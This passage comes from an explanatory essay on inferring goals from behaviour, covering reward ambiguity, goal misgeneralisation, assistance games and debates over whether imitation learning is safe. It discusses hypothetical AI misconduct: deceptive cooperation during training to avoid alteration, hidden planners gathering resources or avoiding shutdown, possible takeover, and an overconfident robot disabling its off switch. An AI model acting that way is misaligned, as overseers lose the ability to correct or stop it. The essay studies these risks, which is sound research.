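This problem doesn't affect a robot that only imitates, because it can combine whichever reward it inferred with the matching planner and reproduce the courier's turns. The problem matters when engineers give the reward alone to a good planner, which is the usual reason for inferring a reward. A robot that has inferred that the courier loves hills will then seek out hills. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that limits how cautious a robot can be. For any policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. The learner can't rule out that reward, because every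 reward fits the recordings under some planner.

### Why the simplest account doesn't win

The obvious response is to reject these accounts as contrived and choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps:

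1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only a few more lines to apply one to the other and output the policy. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to build any of the accounts in the table.
3. Each account in the table is therefore within a few lines of the shortest account possible.

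Suppose the shortest program for the courier's policy is 10,000 bits long and each conversion adds 100 bits. The accounts in the table then take at most 10,100 bits, and no sensible account can take fewer than 9,900. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the account in which the courier loves hills is about as simple as the one in which the courier dislikes them.

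Two penalties are simpler than a long list of turns, but the habit account can be shortened in the same way. Its planner can contain a program that works out the turns from a map and two penalties, while the reward stays at zero. The shortest program may well do the right calculation, but we can't tell from its length which part of it to call the courier's wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a sensible account is probably longer than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how each bias works. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would need to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments. The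 claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, and a programmer could always invent a language in which that account is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate a sensible account from its opposite in any ordinary language.

### What else can narrow the choice

People constantly judge one another's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a learner could infer the rest from a few of them and enough data.

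The maximum-entropy formula already contains such an assumption, because it makes better routes more probable than worse ones. The formula therefore excludes the anti-rational courier, but it also treats every mistake as random. If a driver repeatedly makes the same mistake, the learner will interpret it as a preference.

Data on how a person reaches a decision can also help a learner infer her purpose. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. These rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and the call fits both. Observing how she decided could show which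 is right, because she would call expecting to win if she wanted money, and expecting to lose if she wanted to flatter him. But we would have to know which part of her brain, or of a program, represents her chance of winning.

A written reason, such as the courier's note about avoiding the hill, is easier to obtain. It rules out a love of hills if we assume the courier is honest and understands their own motives. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, but the driving data can't confirm either.

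### How wrong the model of the expert can be

A learner has to assume something about the expert, so it matters how much error in that assumption it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this tolerance for the standard models of the expert, assuming unlimited data and a learner that may infer any reward.

A learner that assumes the expert always acts optimally tolerates no error. A safer assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. The inferred reward will have the right optimal policies even if the real expert doesn't follow that formula, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

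If the reward also has to rank every pair of policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how random the expert is. The same is true of the maximum-entropy model. For example, doubling the courier's assumed randomness constant doubled the inferred difference between the roads but didn't change which road ranked higher.

None of these models is robust to an error in the dynamics or the discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error can do a lot of damage, though they had presumed two years earlier that it would do only a little. Their measure of the distance between two rewards is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. However small the error, a learner that may infer any reward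 isn't guaranteed to infer one at a distance below 0.5 from the true reward.

They illustrate the problem with a grid where the ground may be slippery. When an expert on slippery ground tries to move right, it goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. These two rewards fit their description:

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
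|---|---:|---:|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, trying to move right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and trying to move up or down earns 0. An expert with reward A therefore behaves exactly like an expert with reward B.

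On firm ground the diagonal movements never happen, so moving right earns 1 under reward A and −1 under reward B. This makes the two rewards exact opposites, at a distance of 1. A learner that wrongly assumes the ground is firm sees the same behaviour from both experts, so it has to infer the same reward for both. That reward must be at least 0.5 away from A, B or both.

A tiny error in the discount factor can do similar damage if the rewards are large enough. Suppose the courier gains 900 points for entering a café and loses 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. With a factor of 0.91, entering the café gives a net loss of 10 points, which could reverse a mild preference for the road that passes it. Researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary far more than this.

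These are worst cases, and they can occur only if the learner could infer such strange rewards. A learner that can only set separate penalties for distance and climbing cannot represent the café bonus. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them.

They also show that, for any model in which a small change in reward makes only a small change in behaviour, a slight error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, if a courier takes the flat road on 50.5% of mornings and the recordings show 49.5%, the learner will infer a preference for the hill. This is less worrying than it sounds because, unless the courier chooses very carelessly, a split this even means the courier is nearly indifferent and loses little if the robot picks the wrong road.

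A more ordinary mistake is to misjudge which options the expert has. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that this can be catastrophic. If the courier has never heard of the canal path but the learner assumes they have, the learner will conclude that the courier dislikes it.

### Learning the habits from data

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, learn how an actor behaves for each purpose instead of assuming a choice rule. Their task is goal recognition, in which a program infers from the start of a trip which of several known destinations the actor is heading for.

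In one example, a person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Going north first or east first takes the same time to reach the shop, but this person always goes north first, through a park. One morning the person sets off east. A program that assumes only that the person travels efficiently would rate both destinations about equally likely, while one that had learned the person's habit from earlier walks would predict the workplace.

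GRAIL works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations for each possible goal, and use them to train a separate policy for each goal by cloning, GAIL or AIRL.
2. Give every policy the states from the observed part of a new trip, and measure the average squared difference between its actions and the actor's.
3. Choose the goal whose policy has the smallest difference.

The table shows results from a small grid world. The biased actor always preferred one of several equally short routes, and the inefficient actor turned around on the spot before each action. The baseline learned to reach each goal from the true reward, using a standard reinforcement learning method. Scores are F<sub>1</sub>, which penalises both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

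| Actor | Goals | Share of trip seen | Baseline | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biased | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Elhadad and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm, with only 2% of each movement visible. When the movements were noisy, their method scored up to 0.4 higher than another baseline trained with reinforcement learning.

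The large gains for biased actors are partly due to the test's design. GRAIL had seen seven demonstrations per goal from an actor with the same artificial habit, whereas the baseline had never seen that actor. Still, seven is a small number, and a company could collect this kind of information about its own courier. Plain cloning did as well as AIRL on the biased actor and better on the inefficient one, so the program didn't need to infer a reward to recognise a purpose.

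GRAIL can guess the person's destination without determining whether they enjoy the park or just walk through it out of habit. But a robot choosing a new route for this person after the park closed would need that information. The method also requires someone to list the possible goals and label the demonstrations. Elhadad and colleagues programmed the biases themselves and kept the dynamics fixed, so they haven't yet shown that the method works for real human habits or in a changed environment.

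### The coin at the end of the level

A learner can acquire the wrong purpose even when the training signal is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, two purposes require the same actions throughout training but different actions later, and the learner competently pursues the wrong one.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

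The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will pick up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have collected more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each training level. This was enough for the agent to go to the coin wherever they put it, even far outside that range.

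### Predicting which goal an agent will adopt

In the coin experiment, the researchers discovered its goal only by testing the agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' goals from their training history. They trained 298 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in small mazes. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

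Reaching a red cross in training doesn't determine whether the agent should later choose a blue cross or a red ring. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents also often kept their goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the new object had nothing in common with the old one.

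Their prediction method assumes that training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase between its features. If the agent starts with no preferences, the share that goes to feature *i* of an object with features *i* and *j* is

$$\frac{M_{ii}+M_{ij}}{M_{ii}+M_{jj}+2M_{ij}}.$$

*M*<sub>ii</sub> measures how readily the network learns feature *i*, and *M*<sub>ij</sub> measures how strongly learning one feature affects the value of the other. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, shape receives (8.88 − 0.41)/(8.88 + 4.52 − 0.83), or 67%, of the value of a red cross, but only 44% of the value of a red diamond. This difference matches the agents' different choices.

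The same calculation explains why early training can block later learning. If an agent already values red because of the red cross, a red ring starts out with some value, so later training adds less value to the ring shape.

The method used 57 fitted numbers, shared by all the agents, and predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% by a measure that ignores how often agents reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% on the first measure, so the earlier stage mattered. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version that ignored it scored 87.1%. These figures come from the data that Brown and Young used to fit the method, but its error was only slightly higher on training histories that they held out. They used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and networks of this type have a known preference for shape.

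### What carries over to imitation

The agents in the coin and maze experiments learned by reinforcement, from a reward for reaching the correct object, rather than from demonstrations. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on how they trained. If an expert always collects a coin at the right-hand end, a cloner that learns to run right will have the same loss as one that learns to seek the coin. A learner that infers a reward from the demonstrations could just as easily infer one for reaching the wall. The trading clerks that Baines and colleagues trained on demonstrations had the same problem when the fairest crew was also the cheapest, as did the models in the cheese experiment.

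The remedy should also carry over, since demonstrations with the coin in different places would separate the two purposes, just as recordings from a well-chosen second town separate the courier's penalties. Brown and Young also connect their findings to causal confusion in cloners. They trained no agents on demonstrations, however, so it is less clear that goals learned early in imitation would persist in the same way.

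Imitation and reinforcement learning may differ more in how skilfully the learner pursues the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had practised on thousands of levels, so it could cross new ones. A behavioural cloning agent trained on a few recordings may learn to run to the right but still fall into the first unfamiliar pit.

### Clumsy errors and skilful ones

A cloner's typical mistakes look like incompetence. The cloned Mario got stuck against an obstacle, and the policy that repeated its last action never left the kerb. Such errors can be dangerous, especially when a car fails to brake, but they are often easy to notice and don't usually serve a consistent goal.

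A robot that has learned the wrong reward may navigate well but pursue the wrong goal. If the reward still includes a bonus for the customer's old address, the courier's robot will get around closed roads, avoid steep hills and deliver every parcel to that address. Someone watching it drive would see no sign of a problem. Improving its planner or its map would only make it deliver to the wrong house more reliably, whereas a cloner that gets stuck at a barrier delivers nothing.

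Planning can also magnify a small mistake in the reward. The courier took the hill on a quarter of mornings, and a cloner would do the same. If a reward learner wrongly rates the hill slightly higher and always chooses the route it rates best, it will take the hill every day. Planning with the same randomness as the courier would limit this error, but it would also stop the learner from improving on the courier when the reward is right.

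A cloner with enough data can also be skilful, so the contrast isn't absolute. The trading clerks had learned only by imitation at that stage, yet a few contradictory examples led them to depart from the charter, with no sign of the change in conversation.

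## What this means for the safety of systems trained by imitation

A trading clerk that picks the cheapest crew does little harm, but some researchers fear that a far more capable system with the wrong aims could cause human extinction. They disagree about whether training a system to imitate people reduces that risk.

### A good imitator does what a person would do

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term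 planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict the planners and say regulators can safely treat imitators differently.

The guarantees for behavioural cloning support part of this argument, at least under the same conditions as the demonstrations. In the earlier example with 1,000 demonstrations, the cloner will do something the expert would never do on at most 3.4% of runs. That limit is far too high if the act is catastrophic, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 34 million demonstrations.

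The safety case therefore depends on what an imitator does when it fails to copy. A takeover would require a long series of well-chosen actions, so the danger would come from errors that all serve the same goal. Random slips, such as an odd word or a wrong turn, are very unlikely to lead to a takeover.

Some critics object that nobody has ever had total power, so the training data can't contain examples of what a person would do with it. Some people would probably use it to dominate everyone else, and a faithful imitator might do the same. This objection weakens the argument that an imitator wouldn't seize control more than the argument that it wouldn't cause human extinction, because few people would want extinction even if they had total power.

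A system may also be unable to imitate people well. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates behaviour it can't match. He considers it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. But maximisation has its own problems, which he would like to avoid by fixing direct imitation.

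### Two arguments for a hidden planner

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In most of these arguments, the danger is that a goal-directed process inside the imitator could take over its behaviour.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a network that imitates their decisions well should learn something close to their planning process. The copy won't be exact, though, and may lack a person's limits. For example, a network trained to imitate a courier who plans only to the end of the day might learn to plan without an end date, which could be simpler because it needs no rule about when to stop. Its plans might then include gathering resources or avoiding being switched off, since these help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is and noted that mistakes in imitation might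 be fairly harmless.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model of people as unlimited planners would predict their behaviour badly. Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure that a task succeeded, and even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that. A network could model people as perfect planners in a few situations and as ordinary people in the rest, but this would be a strangely complicated account of the data. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change to the network that would improve its predictions.

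This reply works best when the data show people passing up actions an unlimited planner would take. The courier's recordings don't show this, because someone planning a day ahead and someone planning a decade ahead might take the same road every morning. The training loss would then be the same for both, as it was for seeking the coin and running to the wall. A large collection of human writing is better evidence because it shows people giving up, going home and settling for results that are good enough. The safety case is therefore stronger for a language model than for a robot trained on one job.

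The other argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. A system that imitates someone working out how to achieve a goal must itself be able to reason about how to achieve goals. The part that does this reasoning might discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its own goals.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the planning part of an imitator needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and that it returns only a plan. Suppose the imitator is predicting a woman who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. It may work out which emails would get the computers built without sending them. The calculation would be dangerous if the actions on the list were writing values into the machine's own memory, because finishing the calculation would then carry out the plan.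 But a system doesn't need to be given those actions to imitate human reasoning.

If developers connect the imitator to a real email account, it will send emails, which should be the ones it predicts the woman would send. The plan behind them will therefore reflect roughly her skill and aims. An imitator of someone dishonest could still do a lot of harm.

### Adding reinforcement learning

The safety case doesn't directly cover today's leading language models, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as reinforcement learning agents constrained to stay close to a purely predictive base model. The constraint is a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, so the penalty is larger when an agent favours actions to which the base model assigns low probability.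 The paper shows that this constraint can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about the person it imitates.

Suppose the courier never drives on the pavement, but the imitator assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the courier always does. A robot that earns rewards for fast deliveries could drive on the pavement every day for a total penalty of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The penalty stops growing because each trip raises the probability that the imitator assigns to further trips. If the penalty used the real courier's probabilities, it would be infinite from the first trip.

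The 2024 version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends a pessimistic imitator as the base. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and requests human help when the hypotheses differ too much. Some plausible hypotheses describe a courier who never drives on the pavement, so the robot can't either. The rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". With suitable settings, this restricts the robot at least as much as tying it to the real courier would. But it may rule out nearly everything, so the robot could need human help indefinitely.

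### Imitating someone who has goals

Suppose the courier's robot reaches the closed road, turns round and goes over the hill, as the courier would have done. No recording shows this detour, so the robot must have inferred that the courier was trying to reach the customer and that another road leads there. A goal-directed agent would make the same calculation. One participant in an online debate about whether people will build goal-directed AI argued on these grounds that an imitator has to become goal-directed to cope with new situations. If so, leaving out an explicit goal does little to make the system safe.

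Defenders of imitation replied that an imitator is only as goal-directed as the person it copies. If a courier became cleverer, they would get better at achieving their aims, but a cleverer imitator of that courier should only get better at predicting them. The imitator also takes its goals from the courier, so if the courier stops delivering parcels and starts collecting glass, an imitator that is still learning will do the same. It has no reason to defend the old goal by gathering resources or resisting being switched off, except where the courier would.

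This second reply requires the imitator to keep learning, as its defender accepted. A network that stops learning after training on parcel deliveries will probably keep delivering parcels. The defender also assumed that the imitator can recognise when it is uncertain and ask what the person would do, for example if it came across a resource that nobody in the data had seen. A system trained with today's methods would extrapolate instead, and might take the resource, leave it alone or destroy it.

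An imitator may also be unlike the people it imitates. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar without becoming drunk herself. But Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns the imitator's behaviour, so the comparison threatens it only if the imitator has aims of its own and a reason to stop imitating.

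Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training like that of today's most capable models could produce both deception and goals that carry over to new conditions. Cohen and Hutter consider a version in which a goal-directed part of an imitator cooperates during training to avoid being altered, then pursues its own goal after release. They answer that the network would also need a part that predicts people, and during training the goal-directed part would do nothing except approve the predictions. Since that job requires no capability, training would tend to turn the idle part into something that improves the predictions.

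They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and that networks which reuse the same parameters for several purposes complicate it. Both sides are reasoning about how training would affect such a network, and neither has an experiment that tests this.

### Assistance games

Stuart Russell wants machines to model human aims explicitly but never to be certain of them. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. A capable machine with a fixed objective may therefore do serious harm in pursuing it.

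In a 2023 talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Stuart Russell argued that "imitation learning is not alignment." He separated goals that anyone can achieve on another person's behalf, such as painting a wall, from goals that refer to the person who has them. If he wants coffee, a robot should make him a cup, but a robot that copied his goal would drink the coffee itself. Copying a desire for coffee is harmless, but copying a desire for power is not, and people have many goals that refer to themselves. An ordinary reward learner could make the same mistake if it treated the inferred reward as its own.

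His alternative is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function. The reward depends on parameters θ that only the person knows at the start. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{R};\theta)\Big],$$

where *a*<sup>H</sup> is the person's action and *a*<sup>R</sup> is the machine's. The machine has to estimate θ from what the person does.

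Suppose the flat road is closed and the courier's robot must choose between the three-kilometre hilly road and the nine-kilometre canal path. The robot assigns equal probability to the climb counting for three flat kilometres and to it counting for ten. The table gives each route's equivalent in flat kilometres.

| Choice | Climb counts for 3 | Climb counts for 10 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
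| Hill | 6 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Canal path | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Ask, then choose | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

If it can't ask, the robot should take the canal path. Asking saves an average of 1.5 km, so it is worthwhile if the delay is equivalent to less than that.

The same calculation applies to an off switch. Suppose the robot sets off for the canal, and the courier can stop it and send it over the hill. The courier will do this only if the climb counts for three, so leaving the switch working also saves 1.5 km on average. Russell shows more generally that a robot has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off as long as it is uncertain what the person will choose. His result assumes that people use the switch sensibly.

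### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger assistance game in the video game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the plan, and there are over 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. Each correct block placed or removed earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

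The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network uses what has been built so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and the network then learns to choose the actions that come out best.

The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person, which combined a behavioural cloner with planning. They had recorded only 18 building sessions with five people. The cloner alone predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while real people finished 95%. Simulated people that acted almost optimally built too fast and predicted real actions very badly. The combination was reasonably accurate on both building speed and predicted actions. So even a method that explicitly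 models purpose relied on imitation to model the person.

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant by imitation. It first learned to predict the builder's actions in 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the plans. It then learned to copy an expert human assistant. They tested each assistant with the simulated person on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
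|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then copying an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a user study, 16 people each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Without knowing which assistant was which, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one session it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

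The comparison put imitation at a disadvantage, because the imitator had only nine recorded sessions of expert assistance to copy, whereas AssistanceZero could practise at length and receive a reward based on the true plan. But practice alone wasn't enough. A standard reinforcement learning method with the same kind of practice built at most 7% of a house, while AssistanceZero built 27% in the same test. The standard method mostly learned to leave the blocks alone, because its early guesses were usually wrong. Training it to predict the plan as well didn't help, so AssistanceZero's advantage seems to come from using its predictions to plan its actions.

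The experiment measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. When the researchers rewarded the standard method only for the blocks it placed, it became slightly more helpful. But they warn that an assistant with this reward could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with messages as the actions and a task description that only the simulated user can see. A model would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. The earlier essay *learn policies or goals*, however, argues that inferring people's aims through inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot more work before it can guide very intelligent systems, and that a system could instead look for actions that people would approve of.

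### Asking people to judge the explanation

People can't always provide or check the right answer. A system trained on questions that people can answer might learn to say what a person would say, even when it has better information. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) describes a possible remedy based on an idea of Christiano's.

One example is a program that has to identify dog breeds. Every husky in its labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A network could learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". A person who had never heard of huskies would find it more plausible that the word means a fluffy, wolf-like dog.

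The method uses this judgement to choose a set of written instructions, *z*:

1. Train one model to predict how plausible people would find any given instructions, and another to predict how people would label a photograph if they followed them.
2. Search for the instructions with the highest score,

$$\log P(z)+\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,z),$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is a labelled photograph and *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label.

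3. Give these instructions to people and ask them to label some of the new photographs.
4. Train a model on their answers and use it to label the rest.

The last model trains on the same kind of photograph it will label, so its labels don't depend on how it would extend a rule from snow to grass. People decide how the rule applies to grass by following the instructions.

Suppose people find the wolf description 100 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both fit the labelled photographs equally well, the wolf description scores higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. But if people following the snow rule would give the correct label a probability of 95%, and people following the vaguer wolf description would give it 90%, the snow rule gains ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054, with each photograph and has the higher score after 86. People's judgement is therefore most useful when the explanations fit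 about equally well, or when the sensible one can be stated precisely.

It may be hard to state precisely what a model has learned. Barnes notes that a text containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long, and that people might not understand written instructions about how proteins fold. The method also requires searching through possible texts, which is difficult. She calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

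She also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry labels, such as "dog ears". People would judge whether the labels match the way the parts connect. If a snow detector could activate the husky detector without any contribution from the ears or coat, they could reject the explanation. This resembles another proposal, in which people inspect a trained network to learn what it has discovered but never let it act.

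### What the positions disagree about

Cohen and Hutter accept that a good imitator may contain planning, but they expect it to reproduce human plans with human limits. Their critics expect some of those limits to disappear in new conditions. To test this, researchers could train imitators on experts who never plan beyond the end of the day, then put the imitators in situations where longer plans would work better. If the imitators kept to the limit, Krueger's argument would look weaker, at least for systems of that size. The experiment would be most informative if it varied how often experts in the training data turned down a longer plan.

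The dispute would matter less if people could read a system's goals. AssistanceZero makes this fairly easy, because its network gives a probability for every type of block in every position. Barnes would choose only explanations that people can read. A cloner has no separate record of its goals to examine, and asking it about them is unreliable, as the trading clerks showed. Even a readable reward may differ from the person's own, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

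Russell's proposal depends on the machine staying uncertain. If the courier's robot becomes 99% sure that the climb counts for ten kilometres, the off switch is worth only 30 metres to it. If it expects to lose more than that to accidental stops, it does better, by its own estimate, to disable the switch. Disabling the switch would be worst when the robot is confidently wrong, because that is when the courier most needs it.

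Training can encourage such overconfidence. AssistanceZero's plan predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, although the error margins overlap.

A machine's uncertainty also covers only the goals its designers allow for. In Minecraft, these include every possible arrangement of blocks, so the true plan is always among them. Suppose instead that the courier's robot can consider only distance and climbing, but the courier avoids the hill because it is icy. Each time the courier stops the robot there, it will become more certain that the climb is the problem.
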